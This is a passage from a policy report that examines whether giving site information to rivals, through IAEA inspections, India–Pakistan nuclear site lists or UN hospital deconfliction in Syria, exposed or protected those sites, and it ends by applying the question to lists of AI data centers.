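As in the first case, senior American officials took Saddam's refusals as evidence of weapons, although some analysts pointed out that he might be protecting his own security, according to Coe and Vaynman. The intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. Saddam misjudged the Americans too. He thought so highly of the CIA that he assumed it knew he had no banned weapons, according to a Stars and Stripes (2024) review of Steve Coll's book *The Achilles Trap*. He would then have seen little need to prove it.

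Iraq's earlier lies did at least as much harm as the spying. Its belated admissions in 1995 convinced inspectors and American leaders that there must be more to find. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls this the "cheater's dilemma", a term War on the Rocks also applies to the episode. Even real cooperation could look like guilt. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that an intercepted order to remove references to nerve agents was proof of concealment. A Pentagon study of Iraqi records later found that he had misread the order, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*.

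In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that future inspectors should, wherever possible, be UN employees rather than experts on loan from governments. Springer reports that Annan, Butler and Ekeus all worried that the spying charges would make later agreements harder to verify. In September 2002, with war approaching, Iraq sent the Security Council a letter citing Ekeus's radio interview as evidence of espionage. Scoop's *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (2002) reproduces the letter. Iran has since made similar accusations against the International Atomic Energy Agency.

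## Did international inspections help kill Iran's nuclear scientists?

Since 2010, Iranian officials have accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of helping the killers of Iran's nuclear scientists. The agency runs safeguards, a system of declarations, inspections and cameras to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In Iraq's case, the American government eventually admitted part of what Saddam's officials had alleged. Nobody has made a comparable admission about Iran, so the accusation rests on the evidence Iranian officials have offered.

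### The killings of 2010 to 2012

On January 12, 2010, a remote-controlled bomb killed the physicist Massoud Ali Mohammadi outside his home in Tehran. On November 29, bombs on two cars killed another physicist, Majid Shahriari, and injured Fereydoun Abbasi and his wife. Two men on motorcycles shot Darioush Rezaeinejad outside his daughter's kindergarten in July 2011. On January 11, 2012, a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant, and a colleague in the same car. The United States denied any involvement. Israel usually declined to comment, but *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) quotes a former senior intelligence official as saying that people usually assumed the Israelis were responsible.

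Iran first blamed the IAEA three days after the November 2010 attacks. Its envoy in Vienna, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told reporters that experts who had cooperated with the agency had then found their names on UN sanctions lists, according to Trend's *Iran: IAEA responsible for assassination of nuclear experts* (2010). The Security Council had listed Abbasi in 2007 as a senior Defense Ministry scientist. Eight days after Soltanieh spoke, Iran's ambassador in New York wrote to the UN about the same attacks, but his letter blamed only "certain quarters" and did not mention the agency (United Nations, *Identical letters dated 10 December 2010*, 2010).

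In October 2011 President Ahmadinejad told a conference in Tehran that Iranian investigations had found the IAEA giving scientists' names to "the Zionists", as Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists* reported. A month later, just after the agency issued a long report on signs of Iranian weapons research, Soltanieh wrote to its director general, Yukiya Amano, that publishing scientists' names had made them targets for assassination. He also reserved Iran's right to seek damages from the agency, according to The Jewish Chronicle.

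Kreider and Momtaz found that the report linked only one named scientist to the program, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the Security Council had publicly sanctioned in 2007. Ali Mohammadi, Shahriari and Rezaeinejad were already dead when the report came out, so it cannot have helped anyone find them. The agency declined to comment on the charge that it had put people at risk.

The most direct exchange followed Ahmadi-Roshan's death. Eshagh Al Habib, Iran's deputy ambassador to the UN, said there was a "high suspicion" that the killers had used the sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. He pointed out that Ahmadi-Roshan had recently met inspectors. In remarks from Iranian television quoted by the American blog emptywheel, a Foreign Ministry spokesman stated as fact that people posing as inspectors had given names to terrorist groups. IAEA spokeswoman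 Gill Tudor replied, "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him." The Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* (2012) quotes her reply and adds that Ahmadi-Roshan was not on the sanctions list.

His meeting with inspectors is weak evidence that the agency helped his killers. Inspectors spent more than three weeks in October and November 2011 checking the inventory at the main Natanz plant, so many of its managers probably met them that autumn. If 90 percent did, a manager targeted without any help from the agency would still have had a 90 percent chance of having met inspectors. Tudor's denial doesn't settle the matter, since an inspector could have met a man whose name officials at headquarters didn't recognize. Soltanieh himself wrote to the chairman of the agency's governing board six days after the killing, in a letter reproduced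 in the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 9 de febrero de 2012* (2012). He asked for measures to protect scientists and did not accuse the agency of leaking anything.

By September 2012 Abbasi had recovered and was running Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. He told the IAEA's annual conference that "terrorists and saboteurs might have intruded the Agency". His evidence, in *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi* (Abbasi, 2012), was the timing of an inspector's request. On August 17 explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant, and early the next morning an inspector had asked for an unannounced visit. Abbasi asked who other than an inspector could have got inside so quickly to record the failures. The timing is suspicious, but unannounced visits are meant to be unpredictable, so one will occasionally follow an accident or an attack by chance.

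Abbasi had a stronger complaint about what the agency published. He said its reports gave saboteurs the number of centrifuges and the exact amounts of enriched uranium, and that he had asked the director general in May to stop publishing these figures. The figures could help an attacker judge whether sabotage had worked, as they could have after Stuxnet. But in the same speech, Abbasi boasted that the people plotting against Iran had learned from these reports that they were failing.

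### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush on a road outside Tehran on November 27, 2020. This time Iranian diplomats mainly accused Israel. Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's envoy in Vienna, asked the agency to condemn the killing and argued that Israeli officials had incriminated themselves by repeatedly naming Fakhrizadeh, according to Tasnim's *Iran Urges UN Nuclear Agency to Condemn Killing of Scientist*.

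Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, even seemed to reject the theory Soltanieh had put forward ten years earlier. Al Jazeera's *Iran's Zarif warns of 'misinformation' over scientist's killing* (2020) describes a post in which he warned of a "targeted misinformation campaign" and pointed to early reports in Farsi-language media that Israel's spy service, Mossad, had got the scientist's name from UN lists. Zarif had a stake in the question, because he had negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal, which let inspectors see far more of the program, and his opponents at home were using the killing to attack that policy.

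Some members of parliament called for an end to inspections. In AFP's *Iran has nothing to gain from halting inspections* (2020), Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, replied, "We understand the distress", and added that nobody, "starting with Iran", would benefit from less inspection.

Inspectors are an unlikely source of information about Fakhrizadeh's movements. Iran had refused the IAEA's request to interview him, according to the Security Council resolution that sanctioned him in March 2007.

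### The documents of 2025 and the accusations of 2026

On June 10, 2025, Iran's Fars news agency reported that Iranian intelligence had obtained a cache of secret Israeli documents. An unnamed intelligence source told Fars that the IAEA had given Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of scientists who were later murdered, a claim repeated in TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran — intelligence source*. Israel attacked Iran three days later. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, the Israeli military has listed eleven nuclear scientists whom it killed in the twelve-day war that followed, and press reports bring the total to almost 20. Abbasi was one of them. The Fars report came before these killings, so its claim about names can only have concerned earlier victims.

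The first documents that Iranian media published did not support the accusation. They seemed to concern Israel's ambassador to the agency and included a request to meet Grossi, according to Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025). The Jerusalem Post found that some were public records of Grossi's visits. Both newspapers are Israeli and hardly neutral, but ambassadors to an international agency routinely ask to meet its head. A letter from the agency's files that identified a scientist would have supported the accusation.

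In September 2025 Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, presented more of the material on state television. Iran International (2025) reported that he claimed to have identified 189 Israeli nuclear scientists and top officials, and that the program displayed names and identity cards. Iran had previously accused the IAEA of supplying this kind of list.

Zarif, by then out of office, had accused Grossi of "complicity in the death of innocents in Iran". He argued that Grossi's reports had given Israel a justification for the strikes, according to Shafaq News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over biased reporting about nuclear program*. The agency's board had declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on June 12, the day before the attack. Zarif's charge could be fair even if nobody leaked a scientist's name.

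The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. At the agency's board meeting on September 8, Iran's delegation complained that past breaches of confidentiality had exposed sensitive information, which others then used to sabotage safeguarded facilities. Al-Alam, Iran's Arabic-language state channel, reported the statement, which gave no examples and linked the leaks only to sabotage of facilities. The delegation also brought up murdered scientists, arguing that killing them would not destroy the country's nuclear capabilities, according to Press TV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026).

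In early November Mohammad Eslami, who held Abbasi's former post as head of the Atomic Energy Organization, told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi himself had in effect become one of Iran's enemies and was "relaying information on to them". Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) notes that the IAEA did not immediately respond. In the published remarks, Eslami offered no evidence and did not mention scientists. Anadolu Agency reported that he was responding to President Trump's threat to attack Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran has dug tunnels. The mountain is a poor example of a site exposed by inspectors, because Iran would not tell Grossi what the tunnels were for when he asked in 2025.

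### What the agency knows and who sees it

The IAEA knows a great deal about declared sites. By late 2011 Iran had declared 15 nuclear facilities and nine smaller locations, all in hospitals. Inspectors checked the buildings against design information from Iran, counted the centrifuges, weighed uranium and took samples. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) gives the number of centrifuge groups installed in each hall at Natanz and reports which equipment at Fordow still lacked cooling and power.

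The IAEA knows less about people. Inspectors meet the managers who escort them and answer their questions, and the agency sometimes asks to interview scientists about suspected weapons work. But much of its information on individuals came from governments. By 2011, more than ten member states had contributed material, including records of foreign travel by people they suspected. A government that had given the agency a scientist's name did not need inspectors to learn it.

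Such a government might still learn whether its information was right. In 2008 the agency showed Iran documents a member state had supplied. In a 117-page reply, Iran dismissed them as forgeries but acknowledged some of the people, places and organizations in them, and the agency reported this. An intelligence service unsure of its own files would have found a partial confirmation useful. The investigation could have improved a target list without anyone breaking a rule, though the report does not identify which names Iran confirmed.

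The agency's founding statute forbids its staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their work. Iran's safeguards agreement also forbids the agency to share what it learns from safeguards with any state, organization or person, except agency staff who need the information and the agency's board. The board has 35 member governments, usually including the United States. The agency may publish summaries about nuclear material only if the board and the country concerned agree.

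Iran relies on these provisions in the IAEA's *Communication dated 14 December 2012* (2012). It complains that the director general's reports contain technical details that should have stayed secret, and that a private institute in Washington posted them on its website almost as soon as they came out. Iran has a respectable legal argument, since it plainly had not agreed to publication. But governments on the agency's board need some of the same figures to judge whether Iran is complying. The reports also keep getting out early. Journalists had much of the November 2011 report before its release, and an Iranian spokesman complained about such leaks in Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

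### How could names have reached the killers?

A member of the IAEA's staff could have passed the scientists' names to Israel. The UN inspections in Iraq had shown how easily a government could use inspectors for its own purposes. But many of those inspectors were on loan from their governments, while the IAEA mostly employs its own. Iran can reject individual inspectors and has often done so, including several of the most experienced in 2023. Iran has never publicly identified an IAEA employee who gave a scientist's name to Israel.

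An intelligence service could also have stolen the names from the IAEA, which has lost secrets to theft. In November 2012 hackers published contact details of more than a hundred experts who had worked with the agency, which admitted that the data came from one of its old servers. The hackers, who used a Farsi name, wanted the experts to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear program. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the 2000s and used them to prepare its answers to inspectors. In May 2025 the agency wrote that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected such documents. If Iran could do this, Israel probably could too, so theft is quite plausible, though Iran's is the only government known to have benefited from it.

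Published IAEA reports are a poor explanation for the killings because they identify so few scientists. UN sanctions lists identify more, and they are the only possible source of targeting information for which the names are public. But they could explain the targeting of only two of the six men whom assassins attacked between 2010 and 2020.

| Target | Attack | On the UN list beforehand? | Source that Iranians suspected or suggested |
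|---|---|---|---|
| Massoud Ali Mohammadi | Killed, January 2010 | No | An Iranian recruited by Mossad |
| Majid Shahriari | Killed, November 2010 | No | The IAEA |
| Fereydoun Abbasi | Injured, November 2010 | Yes | The IAEA and the UN list; Abbasi himself blamed British surveillance |
| Darioush Rezaeinejad | Killed, July 2011 | No | Reportedly a coworker |
| Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan | Killed, January 2012 | No | IAEA interviews and the UN list |
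| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Killed, November 2020 | Yes | Israel, which had named him publicly |

The governments that drew up the list must also have known the names before publishing them. Publication showed that these governments considered the men important, which might have helped an attacker with no intelligence service. But an attacker would not have learned from the list which road Abbasi took to work or when Fakhrizadeh would leave Tehran.

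### What Israel could learn without the agency

Israel took its largest known collection of names directly from Iran. In January 2018 its agents removed tens of thousands of pages of nuclear records from a warehouse in Tehran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu displayed some of them that April and told his audience to remember the name Fakhrizadeh. In August 2025 The New York Times reported that the planners of that June's killings had started with 400 scientists and cut the list to 100, mainly with the help of this archive. The account depends on unnamed officials, who had reasons to advertise an Israeli success, but it is much more specific than anything Iran has offered about the IAEA. The archive cannot explain the killings of 2010 to 2012, which happened years before Israel took it.

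Recruited agents could explain the earlier deaths. Schone and Cole (2011), in *Iranians Finger Mole In Nuclear Scientist Murders*, describe an Associated Press story about Rezaeinejad, based on an intelligence report by an IAEA member state. According to that report, the Iranians suspected that one of his colleagues had links to "unreliable elements" and had leaked information about him. This account is third-hand, and the state that wrote the report may have had reasons to sow distrust in Tehran.

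Iran's courts have not produced much better evidence. Iran hanged a man in 2012 for killing Ali Mohammadi on Mossad's behalf, after he confessed on television. Another man who confessed on television to taking part in the killings later went free, and he told the BBC's Persian service in 2019 that interrogators had tortured him into confessing. Agents inside Iran did help Israel target air defenses, missile launchers and senior commanders in June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul*.

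Phone tracking could show when and where to find a target. The New York Times also reported in August 2025 that Israel had followed senior Iranians by tracking their bodyguards and drivers, who carried phones even when the officials did not. An inspector who had interviewed a scientist at a plant in the spring could not have said where he would be sleeping on the night of June 13.

The opening strike of the 2026 war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, while two government councils were also meeting. In July the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, acknowledged in a Persian-language interview that the enemy had known about the meetings through "an information breach that likely still exists", according to Israel National News' *Iran FM admits suspected Israeli intelligence leak inside regime likely still exists* (2026). He was talking about political and military leaders, so the remark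 does not show how Israel found any scientist. But a service that knew the supreme leader's schedule would hardly have needed the IAEA to find a physicist. In November the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, ordered a shake-up of Iranian intelligence.

### What would count as proof?

The best proof would be an agency document in Israeli hands, such as an interview record, that predated a scientist's death and contained something Israel could not easily have learned elsewhere. An employee's confession would also be persuasive if bank or travel records supported it. So would testimony from a senior agency official with no reason to help Tehran, of the kind Rolf Ekeus gave about Iraq.

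Iran has published nothing of this kind. It says it holds a large collection of Israeli files, and it has broadcast some of them, so it could have shown the page with the names at any time since June 2025. It had little reason to withhold the page to protect a source, because it had already announced where it got the files. Its failure to produce the page therefore counts against the accusation but does not clear the agency, since a careful leak would leave no public trace.

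Iran's complaint about its facilities is much better founded than its complaint about its scientists. The agency's reports contained figures that a saboteur could use, and they reached the public. Iranian officials have tended to present this and the alleged betrayal of scientists as one grievance, which makes the weaker charge seem more credible.

### Austin Long's advice to people who wanted to bomb Iran

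In April 2015, Austin Long, an American political scientist then at Columbia University, argued in The Washington Post that inspections would help an attacker. The United States and other powers had just agreed with Iran on the outline of a nuclear accord, and many American supporters of military action opposed it. In his article, *If you really want to bomb Iran, take the deal*, Long argued that they should support it.

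The usual objection to bombing was that it would destroy the known plants but miss the equipment and workshops Iran could use to rebuild them. The accord would let inspectors monitor the places where Iran made and stored centrifuge parts, so American planners would have a better idea of what to hit. It would also bar enrichment for fifteen years at Fordow, which lies under a mountain, and confine it to Natanz, which was easier to bomb. Governments would learn much of this from reports they were entitled to read, so none of it required a spy among the inspectors.

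Later events support part of the argument. In June 2025 Israel bombed two centrifuge workshops, and the IAEA pointed out at the time that inspectors had monitored both under the accord. But an attack had already damaged one of them in 2021, and nobody outside the Israeli government knows whether the inspections helped Israel choose its targets.

Long considered how well an attack would work, but the accord also changed the reasons for attacking. Iran gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and put most of its centrifuges in storage. Nobody bombed its nuclear plants while the accord was fully in force. The bombing began in 2025, seven years after President Trump withdrew from the accord. By then, Iran had far more enriched uranium and inspectors could see much less. One case cannot show that the accord prevented an attack, but the better targeting information Long expected was evidently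 not enough to cause one.

### What inspectors could see before and after

The Additional Protocol in the table is an agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places at short notice.

| Events | Inspectors' access before | Inspectors' access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Killings of 2010–2012 | Regular visits to declared sites; Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006 | Regular visits continued; Iran refused access to the Parchin military base |
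| Killing of Fakhrizadeh, 2020 | Declared sites, the Additional Protocol, and monitoring of centrifuge workshops | Declared sites only from February 2021, with some camera recordings held back by Iran |
| War of June 2025 | Regular visits to declared sites, with fewer cameras and fewer experienced inspectors | All inspections stopped, then some visits to undamaged sites |
| War of 2026 | No visits to the sites bombed in 2025 | Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while under threat |

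The agency lost almost no access to Iran because of the first accusations. Iran had given up the Additional Protocol four years before the first killing, after the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council. Less than three weeks after Ahmadi-Roshan died, senior IAEA officials were in Tehran for talks. Iran resisted a visit to Parchin, but its stated reason was that the base was a military site that inspectors had already visited twice in 2005.

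Fakhrizadeh's death had a larger effect. Parliament was already considering a bill to restrict inspections, and passed it within days of the killing. The law made the restrictions depend on relief from sanctions, so the killing was probably more an opportunity for its supporters than their reason for wanting it. It took effect on February 23, 2021. The Iran Primer describes a three-month compromise, negotiated by Grossi, under which Iran would keep the agency's surveillance recordings. Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022, after the board had criticized it over uranium traces at undeclared sites.

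The war of June 2025 ended routine inspections. On July 2 President Masoud Pezeshkian put into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency until Iran could be sure that its nuclear facilities and scientists were safe. The agency could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was, so the governments that had bombed the storage sites also had less information. Some inspectors came back that autumn, but only to undamaged facilities.

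In June 2026 Gharibabadi, now a deputy foreign minister, contradicted Grossi's statement that inspectors would visit the bombed sites. He said visits could happen only once sanctions ended, according to Haberler's *İran'dan UAEA'nın nükleer tesis denetimi açıklamasına yalanlama* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that in November Iran told the agency that talks about monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack. At the end of that month Eslami added that the agency had no right to demand inspections of threatened sites while refusing to condemn the strikes on them. Iran has thus made the inspectors' return conditional on an end to sanctions and to the threat of bombing, but not on an investigation of who gave away the scientists' names.

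## Has giving a rival a list of sites ever protected them?

Iran complains that information about its nuclear sites reached its enemies through the IAEA. India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, exchange lists of their nuclear sites every New Year's Day, and each has promised not to attack the other's. Nobody has verified an attack on any of these sites since the promise. Aid groups in Syria also hoped to protect hospitals when they sent the coordinates through the UN to governments at war there, but bombs hit dozens of those hospitals.

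### The India–Pakistan agreement

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India, perhaps with Israeli help, might bomb its uranium enrichment plants. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that Pakistan responded with threats. In 1983 its chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would strike nuclear facilities in Mumbai if India struck the sites near Islamabad. In 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) adds that a huge Indian army exercise in 1986 and 1987 revived Pakistani fears and may have hastened a written agreement.

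India and Pakistan signed their non-attack agreement on December 31, 1988. The text, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, forbids "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country. It covers reactors, enrichment plants and stores of nuclear material, and doesn't distinguish between civilian and military sites. Each government must report the latitude and longitude of its installations every January 1 and whenever anything changes. Pakistan also wanted a clause on regular contacts, but dropped it because India suspected that it would lead to inspections. The two governments first exchanged lists in 1992.

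Both governments keep the lists secret, but the two from 1999 later appeared in a collection of documents. Those lists gave positions only to the nearest minute, or about two kilometers, which is sixty times coarser than the lists in the INF Treaty. Mehmood estimates that a site could be up to six kilometers from its stated position, anywhere in an area of 113 square kilometers. For some sensitive sites, the governments gave only the coordinates of a nearby town.

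Mehmood's conclusion that such lists are useless for targeting is true for anyone who wants to program a missile directly from one, but an analyst with good satellite pictures could soon find a power reactor in an area of that size. The lists' vagueness gives small or underground sites better protection.

The political scientist Julian Spencer-Churchill told Mehmood that the lists could still help a government planning a surprise attack. Mehmood replies that the attacker would need complete lists and the means to destroy everything on them before the victim could retaliate. Either country can also keep its nuclear weapons off its list.

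Nobody outside the two governments knows how complete the lists are. Within days of the first exchange, anonymous Pakistani officials told a news agency that India had left out important sites, but neither government confirmed this. The agreement has no procedure for checking the lists, as Akhtar and Neog point out. Mehmood argues that leaving out a site would not be a violation, because each country may decide what to list. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which defines nuclear installations broadly and requires each country to report them. Mehmood's reading may well describe how the two governments behave, though, since neither has publicly accused the other of breaking the reporting requirement. The ban on attacks applies to "any" nuclear installation, so an unlisted site seems to have the same legal protection as a listed one, but enemy pilots may not know to avoid it.

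India and Pakistan have continued the exchange through nuclear tests in 1998, a war in 1999 and a military standoff in early 2002. Diplomats handed over the lists on January 1, 2025 (ABC News, *Pakistan and India conduct annual exchange of lists of nuclear assets*), and the two countries fought from May 7 to 10 that year. Relations were still frozen on January 1, 2026, but the exchange went ahead, according to Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counts it as the 35th in a row.

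The absence of attacks is weak evidence that the lists protected anything. Mehmood found no verified case of either country attacking the other's nuclear sites, or planning to, since 1988. But neither had attacked in the tense years before Gandhi and Zia made their promise, or in the six years between the promise and the first lists, which included a serious crisis over Kashmir in 1990. A long quiet period could also happen by chance when attacks are rare. If the chance of an attack without any lists were 2 percent a year, there would still be a 49 percent chance of 35 years without one.

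Toby Dalton, an American nuclear policy analyst, thinks that nuclear deterrence keeps these sites safe and that the lists are mostly symbolic. Mehmood answers that the lists help prevent accidents, because planners can mark the sites as off limits. This is plausible, but Mehmood can only presume that planners do this, since war plans are secret.

### Hospitals on the UN's list

In 2014, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, began giving armed forces the coordinates of aid sites in Syria so that the forces could avoid them, a practice it called "deconfliction". Aid groups volunteered the locations, and OCHA forwarded them to the American-led coalition and later to Russia and Turkey. It expected Russia to inform its ally, the Syrian government.

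By late 2018 the list had 778 sites, according to Aron Lund's June 2019 report for The Century Foundation. Twelve organizations with sixty clinics in the rebel-held northwest had joined that April. They did not trust the Syrian or Russian governments to respect the laws of war, but they hoped being on the list would deter attacks, and it would at least make it harder for an attacker to claim ignorance. Other clinics felt they had little choice. Munzer al-Khalil, the head of Idlib province's health directorate, said many donors would not support a facility outside the system.

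Syrian government forces began an offensive in the northwest in late April 2019. The New York Times compiled a list of 182 protected sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them by late December, all hospitals or clinics. Asharq Al-Awsat's *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria* reprints that investigation. Middle East Eye's *Russia reportedly bombed four Syrian hospitals in 12 hours* describes an earlier Times investigation, which found that Russian aircraft had bombed four listed hospitals within twelve hours. Russia denied bombing such places. Its UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told reporters in July 2019 that nine of eleven facilities had not been attacked and that Russian forces had not damaged the other two, according to Rudaw.

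### What the Board of Inquiry found

In August 2019 UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Board of Inquiry into seven incidents in northwest Syria. The Board later dropped one, which concerned a hospital. UN News (2020) reported that Guterres sent the Security Council a summary of the Board's 185-page report in April 2020. The full report stayed confidential, but Hamza reproduces long extracts from the summary in *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*.

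The Board found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out four of the attacks, and "plausible" that they had carried out a fifth. It thought armed opposition groups or the jihadist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had probably carried out the sixth, a shelling that killed eleven people in a Palestinian refugee camp.

These findings are cautious, partly because the Board was not a court and could not visit the sites. Syria did not grant the Board's members visas, according to *UN refrains from directly blaming Russia for Syria hospital attacks*. The Board never named Russia as an attacker, although Britain's UN ambassador had told the Security Council that only Russia and Syria flew aircraft in the area.

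The Board also found that OCHA had sent accurate coordinates for two health centers and a child protection center only to Russia, between four and fourteen months before bombs damaged them. It could not establish whether Russia had passed them to the Syrian government. OCHA had sent the refugee camp's coordinates only to the coalition and Turkey, and the Board had no information that the armed groups in the area ever saw them. The list therefore probably played no part in the attack on the camp, either as a guide for the attackers or as a warning they ignored.

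The Board recommended that OCHA notify every party directly, including the Syrian government, unless an aid group formally objected for security reasons. It also suggested calling the system a "Humanitarian Notification Mechanism", because some aid groups had thought it replaced the laws of war. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect objected in *How a UN Board of Inquiry Failed to Address the Real Problem* (2020) that this focus on the UN's procedures drew blame away from the attackers.

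### Did the bombers use the list?

Some Syrian health workers believed the list had become a "target menu" for the Russian air force. Mark Lowcock, who ran OCHA, told the Security Council in June 2019 that some aid groups felt supplying coordinates "paints a target on their backs", though he did not say they were right, according to Altinget's *We are faced with a humanitarian disaster unfolding before our eyes*. A month later, in *Briefing to the Security Council on the humanitarian situation in Syria*, Lowcock (2019) called it "an extremely important question" whether the parties were using the information to protect sites or to attack them. He had asked Russia what it did with the coordinates and was still hoping for a fuller answer.

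Nobody has publicly shown that the attackers used the list to choose or find a target. Physicians for Human Rights, an American group that documents attacks on medical care, says it does not know whether they did.

Mistakes in the list are the best evidence that the attackers did not need it. In May 2019, bombs hit a hospital whose listed coordinates pointed to an unrelated structure about 765 meters away. The group supporting the hospital then discovered that it had given the UN wrong positions for 14 of its 19 sites. Hospitals that stayed off the list were not safe either. Barnard (2016) reported that a Doctors Without Borders hospital was hit after its staff had decided not to share its location with Russia. One staff member was "100 percent sure" that the attackers had known where it was, because they had informants.

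Other evidence suggests that the list may have helped the attackers. Lowcock noted in May 2019 that many listed sites that were not hospitals had escaped attack. This suggests that the attackers were choosing hospitals, and the list showed which buildings were hospitals and where they were. UN investigators had reported in 2018 that many hospitals had moved into caves and reinforced basements and taken down their red crescents. The list might have exposed these hidden hospitals when an aerial photograph would not. Al-Khalil said that the bombing became more frequent and "more precise" after the clinics shared their coordinates, though a major offensive that had begun could also explain the change.

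Counts of damaged buildings can't show whether the list protected facilities unless we also know how many facilities were on it and how many were not. The Hill's *NYT: Hospitals in Syria are being bombed* reports the newspaper's count of at least 60 damaged health facilities, at least 29 of them on the list. Suppose those minimums were the exact totals, and the region had 100 listed facilities and 200 unlisted ones. Then 29 percent of the listed facilities and about 16 percent of the others were damaged, which makes the list look dangerous. With 200 listed and 100 unlisted, the figures would be about 15 and 31 percent, and the list would look protective. Even the true totals could mislead, because the facilities in the most danger may have had the most reason to join. Physicians for Human Rights describes one facility that was attacked twice more after its staff shared its coordinates to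 build evidence that attackers were targeting it.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Condition | India and Pakistan | Northwest Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Each government gives a list and gets one | Aid groups gave their locations and got none in return |
| Fear of retaliation | Each can strike the other's nuclear sites | Hospitals could not strike back, and Russia could veto action by the Security Council |
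| Sites already known | The main ones | Many, but perhaps not the hidden ones |
| Attacker's interest in the sites | Limited, once both countries could build bombs | Apparently strong |

Prior knowledge explains little of the difference. Pakistan could threaten nuclear facilities in Mumbai nine years before India gave it a list, and Syrian aid workers assumed that the bombers could find most hospitals without help. The other three conditions all favored the Indian and Pakistani sites, so two cases cannot show which condition mattered most. Reciprocity and fear of retaliation are especially hard to separate, because countries that exchange lists, as the United States and Russia did under START, can usually hurt each other.

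In Yemen, OCHA ran a similar system for a Saudi-led coalition, with 64,000 listed sites by late 2018. As in Syria, the aid groups received no list in return and could not retaliate. Yet Lowcock said that year that the system had been "largely effective" in sparing the aid operation from accidental harm. He had reason to speak well of it, since he ran the system and needed the coalition's cooperation, and critics have accused the coalition of bombing hospitals. Still, the contrast with Syria suggests that a list can prevent mistakes by an attacker who would rather not hit a site but can do little to stop one who wants to. Amnesty International has accused Syrian and Russian forces of deliberately bombing hospitals to drive civilians out of rebel areas, which both governments deny.

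India was probably most interested in attacking in the early 1980s, when a raid might have kept Pakistan from getting the bomb. By the time the two countries exchanged lists, that chance had mostly passed. A rival would receive a list of AI data centers at an earlier stage, while it might still hope to prevent AGI by attacking them. But if both states had large data centers, each could retaliate against the other's, whereas the Syrian hospitals had no way to retaliate.

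In 1994 and 1998, India proposed extending the ban to cities and economic targets. Pakistan refused both times. Its army is weaker than India's and its main cities lie near the border, so it relies partly on threatening Indian cities and economic targets to deter an invasion. In 1994 it offered to consider the idea if India pulled back the troops facing Pakistani cities and withdrew its long-range aircraft and missiles, but India did not agree.

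## How much can an attacker learn without being told?

Much of the information in a list of AI data centers would already be public, at least in the United States. Companies announce their largest sites, local governments post the permits online, and anyone can buy satellite pictures of the sites. Declaring a site to a rival adds to the danger only if it reveals something the rival could not have found from these sources.

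### What companies and governments publish

Companies talk about their data centers to impress investors and customers. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, collects these statements. Its *Methodology* mentions a developer's annual impact report, which gave one site's power capacity and number of chips, and a company owner's social media posts.

Announcements can be badly wrong about dates. In April 2025 the builder of a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares such statements with satellite images. An image taken eighteen days before the announcement shows parts of the foundations still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The builder may have meant something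 else by "steel structures". But it had also promised to have the site running by September 2025 and later gave December 2026 for the first phase, so an attacker who relied on the original date would have struck a site still under construction.

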